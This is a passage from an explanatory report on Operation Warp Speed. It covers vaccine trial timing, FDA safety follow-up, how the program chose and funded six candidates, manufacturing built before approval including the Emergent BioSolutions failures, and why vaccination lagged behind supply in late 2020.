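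Deliberately infecting volunteers probably wouldn't have saved much time. Researchers first have to produce the virus under strict containment and find a dose that infects people without making them badly ill, which takes months. Testing a vaccine on young volunteers also can't show how well it protects older people, who were in the most danger. In Moderna's large trial, efficacy was 95.6% in people under 65 and 86.4% in people 65 or over, although there were so few cases among the older volunteers that the difference could be due to chance.

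Above all, the FDA would still have wanted safety data from thousands of people. Moderna's trial produced convincing evidence of efficacy before the safety follow-up was long enough, so getting that evidence sooner would not by itself have brought authorization forward. Earlier authorization would have required the FDA to accept less follow-up or Moderna to start its large safety trial sooner. A challenge trial would have been much more valuable if infections had been rare in the autumn of 2020. Grigoryan and Pulendran thought such trials could probably speed up vaccine development, but wanted scientists, doctors and ethicists to debate them rigorously first. The first COVID-19 challenge study began in Britain in March 2021, after mass vaccination had started.

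### Financial risk and safety risk

Golob and colleagues write that COVID-19 vaccines went through the same steps as other vaccines, while public money reduced the manufacturers' financial risk. For example, a company that started large-scale production during its trials risked losing money but didn't endanger anyone's health. After rating each vaccine's technology readiness on a scale from 1 (basic research) to 9 (in actual use), GAO similarly concluded that development had generally followed traditional practices, with some adaptations.

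This distinction between risking money and risking safety holds for the main steps, but it isn't perfect. A normal license application includes at least six months of safety data, but the first people vaccinated outside the trials relied on about a third that much. The trials were unusually large, though. With about 19,000 people in the vaccine group, Pfizer's trial had at least an 83% chance of revealing a side effect that affects one person in 10,000.

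Even so, some rarer reactions became clear only after the public began getting the vaccines. The CDC counted 11.1 cases of anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction, per million doses of Pfizer's vaccine and 2.5 per million doses of Moderna's. At Pfizer's rate, its entire trial would have produced about half a case on average. The trials had also excluded people with a history of severe reactions to vaccines. Following participants for longer would not have helped, since more than 70% of the cases began within 15 minutes of the injection.

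Early authorization also made it harder to collect the remaining evidence. Once people could get a vaccine outside the trials, researchers could hardly ask volunteers to stay on a placebo for the planned two years. Moderna offered its vaccine to the placebo group soon after authorization. The blinded part of its trial, in which volunteers didn't know what they had received, ended on 26 March 2021 after a median of 157 days, according to *Examining protective effects of SARS-CoV-2 neutralizing antibodies*. Novavax partly solved this problem by giving every volunteer a second set of injections, with vaccine for those who had received the placebo and placebo for the rest. Everyone got the vaccine without knowing which set of injections contained it.

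These safeguards depended on the FDA being able to insist on them. Trump had suggested that a vaccine might be ready by the presidential election on 3 November, and critics feared that the White House would push the agency to authorize one too soon. The FDA's earlier reversal on hydroxychloroquine gave them some reason to worry.

The FDA kept its two-month follow-up requirement for the vaccines, although Trump complained that the new rules would delay a vaccine past the election. In October it published the requirement in guidance, and FDA officials discussed their standards at a public meeting. The requirement made authorization before the 3 November election practically impossible. Even if Pfizer had injected every volunteer on 27 July, with second doses three weeks later, two months of follow-up would have ended on 17 October. The FDA took three weeks to review Pfizer's actual application,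 and a review of that length would have ended after the election.

Outsiders could also see much of the evidence. The FDA published a detailed briefing on Pfizer's vaccine two days before its advisers, about two dozen independent experts, debated the data in a livestreamed meeting. Ahmed (2020) reported for the news agency AFP that no other regulator was as open. Britain and Canada had already approved the vaccine before the meeting.

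The hurry affected the FDA's review of Moderna's vaccine. The company applied with seven weeks of follow-up and sent longer-term results on 7 December, only 11 days before authorization. The FDA checked the deaths, serious side effects and other important safety events in the new data, but acknowledged that it had not verified the full set as thoroughly as the first. *Pandemic Logistics*, an article in the pharmaceutical trade publication Pink Sheet, called this a trade-off for speed. The trade-off was modest because the FDA had independently reviewed the earlier data and the later results agreed with them. *Long-term safety and effectiveness of mRNA-1273 vaccine in adults* reported that the vaccine's efficacy was still 93.2% by the end of the blinded phase, after a median of 5.3 months.

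## Why did the program back six vaccines, and how did it pay for them?

Operation Warp Speed backed several vaccines because any one of them would probably fail. Officials also spread their choices across three technologies, so that a flaw in one couldn't ruin the whole program. They paid most of the companies both by covering costs in advance and by agreeing to buy doses. Those terms affected what the program cost and how much reason a company had to hurry.

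### Choosing candidates that fail for different reasons

*Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics* (Athey, Castillo and colleagues, 2022) lists the leading vaccine candidates of August 2020 and estimates each one's chance of success. D'Souza and colleagues use the list to show how a funder might choose a portfolio of four. The obvious way is to pick the four with the best individual chances, 28.8% each. Three of these were inactivated vaccines, which contain killed virus, and one was a viral vector vaccine.

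If the four succeeded or failed independently, the chance of all four failing would be 0.712⁴, or 25.7%. That would leave a 74.3% chance of at least one success. But candidates often fail together. The estimates come from a model in Ahuja, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Preparing for a Pandemic*, in which a vaccine can fail at any of four levels:

- There is a 10% chance that no vaccine works against COVID-19.
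- There is a 20% chance that a particular technology doesn't work. For mRNA, which no licensed vaccine had used, the figure is 40%.
- There is a 20% chance that a particular version of the technology doesn't work, such as one type of carrier virus in a viral vector vaccine.
- A candidate in phase 3 has a 50% chance of failing for reasons of its own. For a candidate not yet tested in people, the figure is 86%.

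For an inactivated vaccine in phase 3, the chance of avoiding all these failures is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or 28.8%. The three inactivated vaccines share the first three risks, so a problem at any of those levels eliminates all three. Accounting for these shared risks lowers the chance of at least one success from 74.3% to 63.1%.

The best mRNA candidate had only a 21.6% chance of success, but replacing one of the three inactivated vaccines with it raises the portfolio's chance from 63.1% to 65.8%. A third inactivated vaccine helps only if the inactivated technology works and the other two fail for reasons specific to them, while an mRNA vaccine can also succeed when the inactivated technology fails completely. Under the model's assumptions, adding the third inactivated vaccine to the other three candidates raises the portfolio's chance of success by 4.9 percentage points, and adding the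 mRNA vaccine instead raises it by 7.6.

Companies left to themselves may not spread out in this way. D'Souza and colleagues draw on economic theory suggesting that researchers crowd into the most promising approaches because they consider their own chance of winning, not how much they add to others' efforts. A public funder therefore has reason to reconsider unpopular technologies. Some experts, for example, thought an mRNA vaccine had almost no chance of succeeding.

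Warp Speed's officials picked candidates based partly on early trial data and how easily companies could scale up production. They originally wanted two candidates from each of four technologies, according to American Affairs' *Inside Operation Warp Speed*. The program never invested heavily in the fourth technology, which used a weakened virus that could still reproduce, and the drug company Merck abandoned its vaccines of this type in January 2021. That left two mRNA, two viral vector and two protein vaccines.

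The six vaccines still shared a weakness. They all trained the immune system on the original virus's spike protein, so a mutation in the spike could make all six less effective at once. D'Souza and colleagues note that officials knew of this danger and could have backed vaccines with a second target, but they tentatively defend the officials' decision not to, since a more ambitious design might have delayed the first doses.

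### How many candidates were enough?

The table shows how the chance of at least one success grows as a funder adds candidates from Athey and colleagues' list, each time choosing the one that raises that chance the most.

| Candidates in the portfolio | Chance of at least one success | Added by the last candidate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.8% | 28.8 |
| 2 | 48.4% | 19.6 |
| 4 | 65.8% | 7.4 |
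| 6 | 74.5% | 3.7 |
| 10 | 82.1% | 1.4 |
| 15 | 85.8% | 0.5 |
| 20 | 87.3% | 0.2 |

Later candidates add less because they are weaker and matter only if all the earlier ones fail. No portfolio can have more than a 90% chance of success, since the model includes a 10% chance that no vaccine works.

Some economists wanted a much larger program than Warp Speed. In May 2020, Susan Athey, Michael Kremer, Christopher Snyder and Alex Tabarrok argued in the *New York Times* for spending about $70 billion on 15 to 20 vaccine candidates (extracts in Tabarrok's blog post *In the Race for a Coronavirus Vaccine, We Must Go Big*, Marginal Revolution, 2020). They calculated from past success rates that the government would need that many candidates for a 90% chance of success. They estimated that the pandemic was costing the US economy $150–350 billion a month, so their plan would pay for itself if it ended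 the pandemic two weeks sooner.

At first the program seemed to follow this advice. In June, Tabarrok (2020) wrote in *Fight the Virus* that the government was paying for factories for 14 vaccine candidates, as he and his colleagues had recommended. The program eventually backed six. Ahuja and colleagues later calculated that the best portfolio for the United States would have had 27 candidates, at an expected cost of $55.5 billion.

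Whether the long shots are worth including depends on how much factory capacity each one gets. In one of Athey and colleagues' examples, every candidate gets enough to supply the whole country within three months. Going from five candidates to 15 then raises the chance of success by 15 percentage points and the expected cost by $123.8 billion, which is worthwhile only if getting vaccines three months sooner is worth at least $825 billion. D'Souza and colleagues cite estimates of that value of $390–560 billion for the United States and $3.4 trillion for the world, so the ten extra candidates would be worthwhile only if the funder counted benefits abroad. The 27-candidate plan costs much less because it gives the weaker candidates less capacity.

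A program smaller than the ideal also loses less of the benefit than the gap between six and 27 suggests. In Ahuja and colleagues' model, half the recommended budget, or about $28 billion, still achieves 91% of the net benefit. Athey and colleagues acknowledge that their recommendations may have been too high. For example, they may have underestimated the candidates' chances of success, and they didn't count the economic damage from the taxes that fund such a program.

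### What became of the six

The two mRNA vaccines became the main COVID-19 vaccines in the United States, and companies later based most booster doses on them.

The FDA also authorized Janssen's one-dose vaccine, but it turned out to cause a very rare and dangerous clotting disorder, and officials restricted its use.

AstraZeneca's vaccine never received US authorization, although European regulators authorized it in January 2021 and it became one of the most widely used vaccines elsewhere. Novavax got US authorization in July 2022, 19 months after Pfizer. Sanofi and GlaxoSmithKline had to change their vaccine after an early trial found a weak immune response in older adults. European regulators authorized a later version in November 2022, but it never reached the American public.

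By the summer of 2022, four of the six vaccines had US authorization and a fifth had European authorization. Athey and colleagues point out that this 83% success rate is almost three times their highest estimate for any single candidate. Applying their model to Warp Speed's six, at roughly the stages they had reached in August 2020, gives about a two-in-three chance of at least one success and an average of just over one.

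Officials may have known more about the candidates than outsiders did and chosen well, or the estimates may have been too pessimistic. The result is weak evidence for either explanation, because candidates that share risks also tend to succeed together. Once it was clear that the spike protein was a good target, the odds improved for all six.

If the program had backed only one vaccine, it would have had a good chance of picking one that worked, but it might have waited a long time for it. If it had chosen Novavax's vaccine, which was of a proven type, Americans would have had no authorized vaccine until the summer of 2022. Because several vaccines succeeded, there were also others to replace Janssen's when its side effects came to light.

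### Paying for attempts and paying for success

Push funding covers a developer's costs whether or not it succeeds, while pull funding pays only for success. D'Souza and colleagues compare the two using an example in which two companies must each spend $1 billion to develop a vaccine and build the capacity to make it. Company A has a 50% chance of success, and Company B has a 10% chance.

With pull funding, the prize has to be large enough to make the attempt worthwhile. Company A needs a prize of at least $2 billion because it has a 50% chance of winning. Company B needs at least $10 billion because its chance is 10%. If the government has to offer everyone the same prize, it must offer $10 billion to attract both. Its expected cost is (0.5 × $10 billion) + (0.1 × $10 billion), or $6 billion. With push funding, it can pay both companies' costs directly, for a total of $2 billion.

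The extra $4 billion is expected profit for Company A, which would have taken part for a much smaller prize. The government could avoid this by offering $2 billion to A and $10 billion to B, at an expected cost of $1 billion each. But Athey and colleagues note that companies may know their own chances better than officials do, and that the law may prevent the government from offering different prices.

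Push funding has its own problems. A company that loses nothing by failing has little reason to control its costs or stop a hopeless project, and it may charge unrelated expenses to the government. Grants also attract researchers with unrealistic ideas, and officials may overlook good companies they have never heard of.

Ahuja and colleagues therefore recommended a mixture, with the government paying about 85% of the cost of factory capacity in advance. The company would pay the other 15% and earn it back only if its vaccine succeeded. In Athey and colleagues' example with five candidates, each company needs $10 billion of capacity, so it risks $1.5 billion of its own money. The weakest candidate has an 18.4% chance of success, so to break even it needs a bonus of $33 for each person's course of vaccine, on 250 million courses. Giving the companies a stake in success raises the expected cost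 of the whole program by only about 6%, from $50 billion if the government paid for everything to $53.2 billion.

Warp Speed also used both methods. Its awards from March to June 2020 mostly paid for development, and those from July to December mostly paid for manufacturing or doses, according to GAO's *COVID-19 Efforts to Increase Vaccine Availability and Perspectives on Initial Implementation* (2021). Moderna needed the early money most because it was much smaller than its main competitors. D'Souza and colleagues doubt that it could have quickly raised enough capital to run large trials and expand production.

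Pfizer refused development money but accepted an order for 100 million doses at about $2 billion, which the government would pay only if the FDA authorized or approved the vaccine. Pfizer's chief executive said he wanted to free the company from government bureaucracy. American Affairs suggests that Pfizer may also have wanted to avoid giving the public a claim on its patents. The vaccine still had some development money behind it, because the German government gave $445 million to Pfizer's partner BioNTech.

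Pfizer's contract is the clearest example of pull funding in the program. Sources disagree about the other five. D'Souza and colleagues say all six purchase contracts promised payment once the FDA authorized the vaccine. But the Institute for Progress's *How To Reuse the Operation Warp Speed Model* (2023) reports that the government committed to buying doses from the other five companies even if their vaccines were never authorized. If so, those contracts were closer to push funding, since the companies could expect payment for doses that nobody could use.

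Pfizer finished first, so a large company could evidently move fast without development money from Warp Speed. It is harder to tell how much the purchase contract helped. Nagar, Cacodcar and Kesselheim (2025), in *Advance Market Commitments and Their Role in Public Innovation*, caution that demand for a COVID-19 vaccine was already very high, so the government's orders probably added little.

Nagar and colleagues also examined an earlier case of pull funding. From 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation offered $1.5 billion to subsidize vaccines for poorer countries against pneumococcal disease, a deadly lung infection in children. Only one new vaccine appeared during the program, but manufacturers greatly expanded production of existing ones and by 2020 supplied enough for 50 million children a year. This suggests that purchase commitments do more to expand production than to stimulate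 research, although the subsidy may have been too small to attract new developers.

### Signing contracts quickly

To save time, officials often used "other transaction agreements", which are exempt from many federal contracting rules and let both sides negotiate terms from scratch. American Affairs reports that contracts that would normally take six months took three weeks. GAO's *COVID-19 Contracting* (2021) reports that federal departments had committed at least $12.5 billion to COVID-19 work through these agreements by March 2021.

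GAO criticized how the departments recorded this spending. The federal contracts database listed $7.2 billion of it under a single management firm, which had passed nearly all of it on to five drug companies. GAO was also concerned that the agreements might let companies avoid the usual public rights in inventions made with federal money. The departments replied that they had used the agreements mainly for speed, and they accepted 11 of GAO's 14 recommendations. Speed is a poor excuse for the unclear records, because recording who received the money wouldn't have slowed the negotiations.

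### Why a fixed order gives little reason to hurry

A contract for a fixed number of doses at a fixed price rewards success but not necessarily speed. Athey and colleagues give the example of a company with an order to vaccinate a billion people at $40 each. It earns $40 billion whether it delivers in a month or a year, but delivering in a month takes 12 times as much factory capacity. The company therefore makes more profit by building less capacity and taking longer.

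Gros and Gros (2021), in *Incentives for accelerating the production of Covid-19 vaccines*, analyzed this problem using European Union contracts, some of which gave only a total quantity and a tentative schedule for each quarter. In their model, expanding production is much more expensive when a company does it quickly. The company's profit is

p × Z − (cost of expanding production)

where p is the price per dose, after subtracting the cost of making it, and Z is the number of doses ordered. Since the contract fixes both p and Z, the company can raise its profit only by making the expansion cheaper, which means expanding gradually. If it starts with no capacity, the cheapest schedule delivers only 31% of the doses in the first half of the contract period.

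Doubling the price doesn't change this schedule, because the company still earns the same for a late dose as for an early one. The higher price does make the contract more profitable, which may persuade a company to accept it. A shorter deadline would speed up delivery, but in the model, delivering the same order in half the time makes the expansion eight times as expensive.

Gros and Gros recommend a price that falls as fast as the harm from waiting grows. A company that delays then loses as much as the public does, so it chooses the pace that is best for both. In their main example, production initially grows twice as fast as under a fixed price, and the share of doses delivered in the first half rises from 31% to 44%. The model assumes that a company can always expand faster if it pays enough, which isn't true if a vital ingredient or machine is unavailable.

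Prices would also have to be much higher to match the full harm from delay. Gros and Gros estimate that an immediate dose was worth $500–1,500 to society, while governments were paying about $15–30. Athey and colleagues think a much smaller bonus could be enough when the government has already paid for most of the factory, but they warn that large bonuses might tempt companies to sacrifice quality.

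Penalties for lateness are hard to enforce. By the agreed date, AstraZeneca had delivered only a third of the 300 million doses it had promised the European Union. The EU sued, asking for €10 per dose for each day of delay. The judge instead gave the company more time and limited the penalty to €10 per dose, however long the delay. Even if the court had awarded the full cost of the delay, the company would have gone bankrupt before paying it. *Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply* (Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues, 2021) points out that companies may also refuse to sign contracts if they expect such penalties.

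Castillo and colleagues would rather have governments pay for capacity, meaning a certain number of doses per month from production lines dedicated to the buyer. The company then can't save money by building a smaller factory and making the buyer wait. This also helps other countries, because a new production line can serve them once the first buyer has enough, whereas a government that pays for an earlier place in the queue makes everyone behind it wait longer.

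This works only if the company can get the equipment, materials and skilled staff to expand. If these are scarce, governments that pay for capacity will compete for them, as they would otherwise have competed for doses. Castillo and colleagues therefore also recommend stockpiling materials and paying suppliers to expand.

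## What did building factories before approval achieve, and what was lost?

Building factories during the trials gave Americans tens of millions of doses within weeks of authorization. A company that began converting a plant only after authorization would probably have needed at least seven months to produce any. But doses stayed scarce until the spring of 2021, because money couldn't immediately produce more filling lines, specialized materials or experienced staff. The government also paid for three vaccines that Americans couldn't get in 2021, and for a Baltimore plant that lost almost three doses for every one that the FDA cleared.

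### Getting ready to make a vaccine

Vaccine makers usually work in two stages, often in separate plants. They first make the drug substance, which is the active ingredient in bulk. They then turn it into the finished product and seal it in sterile vials, a stage called fill and finish. Bown (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act*, describes how the Warp Speed companies set up both stages while their trials were still running.

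The companies first needed plants. Experts told GAO that other products were already using most vaccine manufacturing capacity before the pandemic. In 2012, BARDA had set up reserve centers for such an emergency. It assigned one, run by Emergent BioSolutions in Baltimore, to the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines, and another, in Texas, to Novavax's. It also reserved a filling plant in Michigan. Moderna hired Lonza to make its drug substance in New Hampshire and Catalent to fill vials in Indiana. Pfizer used its own plants. It announced that it would spend $150 million to make room in them, and moved more of the production of its existing medicines to outside contractors.

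The developers then had to teach each contractor their process, including the equipment settings and the tests for each batch. This step, called technology transfer, was one of the main difficulties in 2020, but by February 2021 many of the companies had finished it at their large plants.

Supplies also had to arrive on time, so the government paid makers of vials, needles and syringes to expand. In October 2020 it signed a $32 million contract with Cytiva, a major supplier to the vaccine companies, to increase production of cell nutrients, mixing bags and bioreactors, the tanks in which cells grow.

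Finally, each plant had to follow good manufacturing practice, the minimum federal standards meant to ensure that a product is safe and contains the right ingredients at the right strength. Companies could then make and store doses during the trials, but they couldn't release any until the FDA authorized the vaccine.

### How many doses were ready?

By January 2021, five of the six companies had started commercial-scale manufacturing. The exception was evidently Sanofi, which delayed large-scale production after its disappointing early trial.

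Program officials told GAO that companies had released 63.7 million doses by 31 January, about 32% of the 200 million that Pfizer and Moderna, the companies with authorized vaccines, had together contracted to provide by 31 March. A released dose has passed its quality checks and is available for distribution, but it may not have reached a clinic.

The two companies still had two months to meet their deadline at the time of the 32% figure. To meet it, they needed to release about 16 million doses a week, twice the average up to mid-February. Between 22 February and 29 March, companies released an average of 24 million a week, which brought the total to 226 million, according to GAO's *COVID-19* (2021). That total includes some doses from Janssen, so Pfizer and Moderna may not have reached 200 million by themselves. They were at least close, since Bown estimates that each had supplied more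 than 90 million by the end of March.

Merck's later work on Janssen's vaccine suggests how long Americans would have waited if nobody had built factories early. In March 2021, just after the FDA authorized the vaccine, the government arranged for Merck to convert two plants to help make it. Merck was an experienced vaccine manufacturer and the vaccine was already known to work, but Merck's filling line in Pennsylvania took seven months to start, and its drug substance plant in North Carolina produced nothing that year. If Moderna had waited for authorization in December 2020 before preparing its factories, a similar delay would have pushed its first large deliveries into the second half of 2021. The comparison is rough because Merck was making a different type of vaccine and competing with many other plants for equipment.

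Output also rises gradually once a plant opens. In Gros and Gros's model of a one-year contract, the average dose arrives after seven and a half months if the company starts with no capacity, and after six months if it starts with all the capacity it needs. Building early therefore saves some of the ramp-up time as well as the construction time.

### What still held up production

The most serious shortage of plants was in fill and finish. Three industry groups told GAO that too few facilities could do this work, so drug substance might have to wait for a filling line.

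Materials were the next problem. One facility waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that suppliers had typically shipped within a week before the pandemic. It had trouble getting chemicals and the disposable plastic bags that line bioreactors. Bown notes that in May 2021 an executive at ABEC, which makes the bags, said many customers were reporting waits of 10 to 12 months. A fire at an American plant also delayed one raw material by 4 to 10 weeks, and an explosion at a foreign plant forced production of the same material to move to another country.

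Skilled people were also scarce. One vaccine plant struggled to hire middle and senior managers, who answer technical questions on the production floor and are responsible for safety and quality.

The government's strongest remedy was the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets federal agencies give a contract a priority rating. The supplier must then fill that order before any unrated one and pass the rating on to its own suppliers. It can't charge extra for a rated order, but customers whose orders it delays can't sue it for damages. By December 2020, officials had rated 18 supply contracts for the vaccine companies.

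Pfizer refused a rated contract in July 2020. It later had trouble getting materials, perhaps because the other companies were ahead of it in the queue, and its chief executive asked for help. The government gave it a rating on 22 December and in early 2021 extended the rating to cover filling pumps and filtration equipment.

Other remedies dealt with particular delays:

- The Army Corps of Engineers supervised construction, including two new production suites at one site, and oversaw seven agreements to expand the production of vaccines and supplies such as vials.
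- Military planes collected specialized equipment from Europe, and customs officials sped up imports.
- The State Department hurried visas for the foreign technicians and engineers who install and test machines made overseas.
- The Defense Department lent 16 people to two vaccine plants as quality control staff until the plants could hire their own.

These measures seem to have worked for the companies that received them. By March 2021, most of the six told GAO that supply problems weren't holding back production, and all six said the same about staffing. But a priority rating only changes who gets the existing supply first.

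Bown suggests that ratings may even have prolonged the shortages. Suppliers couldn't raise prices for rated orders, so they had less reason to build new capacity. He thinks the government should have paid more suppliers to expand, as it did with the makers of vials and syringes. That was easier for vials, which every vaccine candidate needed, than for the ingredients of a new technology. Nobody had made mRNA vaccines on a commercial scale before, so in October 2020 officials had little way of knowing that the tiny fat particles that carry the mRNA would run short.

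### Did priority for vaccines delay other medicines?

Giving vaccines priority clearly interrupted the supply of at least one other medicine. Tepezza was the only FDA-approved drug for thyroid eye disease, which can cause bulging eyes and double vision. Catalent filled Tepezza vials in the same network of plants it used for COVID-19 vaccines. S&P Global reported that in December 2020 a rated order forced Catalent to break its contract with Tepezza's maker, Horizon, and give the capacity to Moderna's vaccine.

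About 2,000 patients may have gone without Tepezza for more than four months, according to CIDRAP's *Eye disease drug to resupply after COVID-related disruption*. One of them, Vicki Grant, had received six of her eight doses. By the end of March her vision was blurring again and she had stopped driving on freeways. Supplies resumed in April, after the FDA approved larger-scale production.

It is harder to establish how far the problem spread. Program officials told GAO that the ratings were beginning to crowd out producers of other life-saving medicines and of the seasonal flu vaccine. Janssen, which itself benefited from a rating, gave the same warning. HHS replied that worldwide demand for vaccine materials was the main cause of the shortages. These explanations can both be true, since high demand can cause a shortage while the ratings determine which producers have to wait for materials.

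Not every shortage came from the ratings. Pfizer warned hospitals that increased vaccine production might leave them short of an antibiotic and other drugs, Becker's Hospital Review reported. Pfizer made its vaccine in its own plants, so rearranging those plants may have caused the shortages. Bown found no count of the contracts that suppliers broke because of the Defense Production Act.

Foreign vaccine makers complained too. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, which was making AstraZeneca's vaccine, accused the United States of imposing an export embargo on materials. Bown considers this wrong, because the law didn't ban exports. But American orders came first, and officials knew little about what foreign plants needed. In June the government removed the ratings for AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, none of which had a vaccine authorized in the United States.

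### Emergent BioSolutions

The largest loss of doses was at Emergent's Bayview plant in Baltimore. *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022), a report from the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, reconstructs what happened from internal emails and inspection records. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, which harshly criticizes the Trump administration's choice of Emergent, but the dose figures came largely from Janssen and AstraZeneca.

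The government had warnings about Emergent's plant before it signed the contract. In April 2020, BARDA found "substantial evidence" that the plant was not following good manufacturing practice. The FDA inspected it the same month and found poorly trained staff and work areas that were not separated well enough to prevent contamination. BARDA still awarded Emergent a $628 million contract on 24 May, and the administration recommended the plant to Janssen and AstraZeneca. Robert Kadlec, the HHS official who helped design Warp Speed, later told investigators that nobody had told him about the April findings before the award.

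Emergent's managers knew about the problems as well. In June 2020 the FDA told the company it still wasn't ready for commercial production. Sean Kirk, the executive in charge of manufacturing, wrote to a colleague that "room to improve is a huge understatement" and that he had been warning senior executives for a few years. A month later he assured AstraZeneca that Emergent was confident in the plant's quality systems. That July, Emergent signed contracts worth $482 million with Janssen and $174 million with AstraZeneca, and it began making AstraZeneca's vaccine before fixing all the problems.

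Many of the new workers were temporary and had little or no pharmaceutical experience. In October and November, Emergent lost seven batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine to microbes. AstraZeneca sent its own specialists, who found that poor cleaning was part of the cause. A consultant told Emergent on 16 November that some of its work broke the manufacturing rules. Three days later, Janssen's executives agreed to go ahead with production, although their own compliance director had pointed out the risks. In December, Janssen lost about 30 million doses to contamination and an equipment failure.

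On 11 February 2021, about an hour before FDA staff toured the plant, employees removed yellow tags that flagged a possible quality problem with two containers of Janssen's vaccine. They put the tags back that evening. A consultant concluded that they had done it to avoid drawing the inspectors' attention.

The worst failure came to light in March, when Janssen found that a batch from February, equivalent to about 15 million doses, had failed a test. Emergent's staff hadn't decontaminated or disposed of waste properly, and AstraZeneca's vaccine had got into Janssen's. Emergent informed HHS on 26 March, three weeks after Janssen first detected a problem. No contaminated doses reached the public, according to KFF Health News' *Emergent Factory Hid Vaccine Troubles From FDA, Congressional Report Finds*.

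In April the government ended AstraZeneca production at the plant and paused Janssen's. Emergent restarted production in August, after the FDA raised no objection. A year later, *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis, 2022) reported that another 135 million doses were unusable, which raised the total loss to about 525 million.

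| What happened to Emergent's vaccine | Doses |
|---|---|
| Lost to quality failures in late 2020 and early 2021 | About 240 million |
| AstraZeneca doses that expired in quarantine | 60 million |
| Janssen doses made after the restart and lost by May 2022 | About 90 million |
| Janssen doses made after the restart and rejected by August 2022 | 135 million |
| Cleared by the FDA | About 180 million |

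The figure of 525 million doses includes bulk material from batches that Emergent abandoned partway through, converted into the number of doses it could have made, so not all of the doses were ever in vials. The figure is still far higher than the 85 million that the company and officials had disclosed earlier, according to Fierce Pharma's *Emergent destroyed up to 400M COVID-19 vaccines, far more than previously known*.

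HHS ended the contract in November 2021, after paying Emergent $330 million. It didn't ask for the money back, because the FDA had cleared some of the doses for donation abroad. It also agreed to end the contract without formally blaming Emergent, to avoid a long and costly legal battle.

### Which losses were the price of speed?

At-risk spending loses money even when everyone does their job well. Three vaccines, from AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi, were still unauthorized at the end of 2021. The federal contracts that Bown lists for them were worth about $5.4 billion in total, including some money for trials. GAO found that all three companies could collect milestone payments even if their vaccines weren't authorized. But the government could cancel the contracts and pay only for the work already done, so its final loss may have been less than $5.4 billion.

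Most of that $5.4 billion was an expected cost of moving quickly, because nobody knew in the summer of 2020 which vaccines would succeed. The $5.4 billion was also small compared with the harm from delay. The pandemic did that much damage to the US economy in about a day, even at the low end of the estimate by Athey, Kremer and other economists. The spending also had some value, since the FDA later authorized Novavax's vaccine.

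Emergent's losses, by contrast, had little to do with whether the vaccines worked. Inspectors had identified the plant's weaknesses before the contract, and a successful trial wouldn't have fixed them. There were still reasons to choose the plant. Capacity was scarce, and the government's $330 million works out at less than $2 for each dose that the FDA cleared, although the vaccine companies also paid Emergent. But those reasons don't justify starting production there with untrained staff and poor cleaning. AstraZeneca's representatives told investigators that the building was suitable with proper controls and training, so much of the loss was probably avoidable.

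Lending staff to Emergent's plant didn't prevent the cross-contamination. Military quality staff were working there when it happened, and they stayed on as the company kept recruiting. Johnson and colleagues, who worked on BARDA's pandemic response, later concluded that space and equipment are not enough without trained staff, processes that the FDA regularly inspects, and active quality systems. They recommend that emergency plants make products continuously between emergencies. That requires steady funding, and the government struggled to find money to maintain the new capacity after demand for COVID-19 vaccines fell.

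The clearest waste came after Emergent restarted production in August 2021. None of the 225 million doses it made from then until February 2022 was usable. The FDA had authorized Janssen's vaccine months before the restart, so these doses don't count as losses from building before approval.

Emergent's failure probably delayed vaccination more in other countries than in the United States. Americans couldn't get AstraZeneca's vaccine anyway, and a plant in the Netherlands supplied the drug substance for Janssen's American doses. Pfizer and Moderna supplied most of the other doses the country needed. Having several vaccines therefore protected Americans from a factory failure as well as from failed trials.

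### When there was finally enough

Supply overtook American demand during the spring of 2021. President Biden directed every state to open vaccination to all adults by 19 April. According to GAO, officials expected to have enough doses by the end of May to vaccinate 287 million people, more than the country's roughly 265 million adults. The forecast included 87 million doses of Janssen's one-dose vaccine. Without them, the Pfizer and Moderna doses would have covered 200 million people, about three-quarters of adults.

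The rest of the world was short of doses for much longer. Bown estimates that American plants led at first, but that European plants passed their total output in May and Indian plants passed it in June. By the end of the year, the United States had made about 1 billion doses, compared with more than 2.5 billion in the European Union and 1.6 billion in India. The American contracts were meant to supply Americans, and companies had little reason to build more factories that might stand idle once the pandemic ended. Bown argues that the government could have paid for more capacity through new contracts in early 2021, though shortages of materials would have limited how quickly output could grow.

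## Why did vaccination lag behind supply?

Vaccination lagged behind supply twice. In December 2020 and January 2021, doses reached the states faster than clinics could inject them. From late spring 2021, doses and appointments were plentiful, but tens of millions of adults didn't want the vaccine. Earlier funding could probably have shortened the first delay, but there is much less evidence that it would have shortened the second.

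### The December target

Until early December, officials said they would have 40 million doses by the end of the year, enough to vaccinate 20 million people. On 4 December the head of the FDA still said it was realistic to vaccinate that many, according to *U.S. vaccinations in 2020 falling far short of target of 20 mln*, a Reuters story in Stabroek News. By 30 December, clinics had reported giving only about 2.8 million first doses, GAO found in its January 2021 review of the pandemic response.

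Medical Xpress (2020) reported that Slaoui admitted before the end of the month that the program was "unlikely" to meet the goal. According to NBC Connecticut, a Warp Speed spokesman said the program was on track, but he described the goal as allocating 20 million first doses by the end of December and shipping some of them in January. An allocated dose is one that a state is allowed to order, so the program could have met that goal without vaccinating anyone.

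The table shows the CDC's counts of doses shipped and doses given.

| Date | Doses shipped | Doses given | Share given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 December 2020 | 11.4 million | 2.1 million | 19% |
| 30 December | 12.4 million | 2.8 million | 23% |
| 5 January 2021 | 17 million | 4.8 million | 28% |
| 14 January | 30.6 million | 11.1 million | 36% |
| 27 March | 180.6 million | 147.8 million | 82% |

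The program missed its December target by about 17.2 million people. If clinics had immediately used every dose shipped by 30 December, it would still have missed by 7.6 million. The other 9.6 million of the shortfall were doses that had shipped but were not yet reported as given.

Slow reporting explains only a small part of the gap. CDC's *COVID-19 Vaccinations in the United States* says that clinics had up to 72 hours to report an injection and that states could take longer to pass the data on. But the total had reached only 4.8 million by 5 January, so even if every injection added to the count after 30 December had been given by then, the program would have reached less than a quarter of its target.

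### Who was responsible after delivery?

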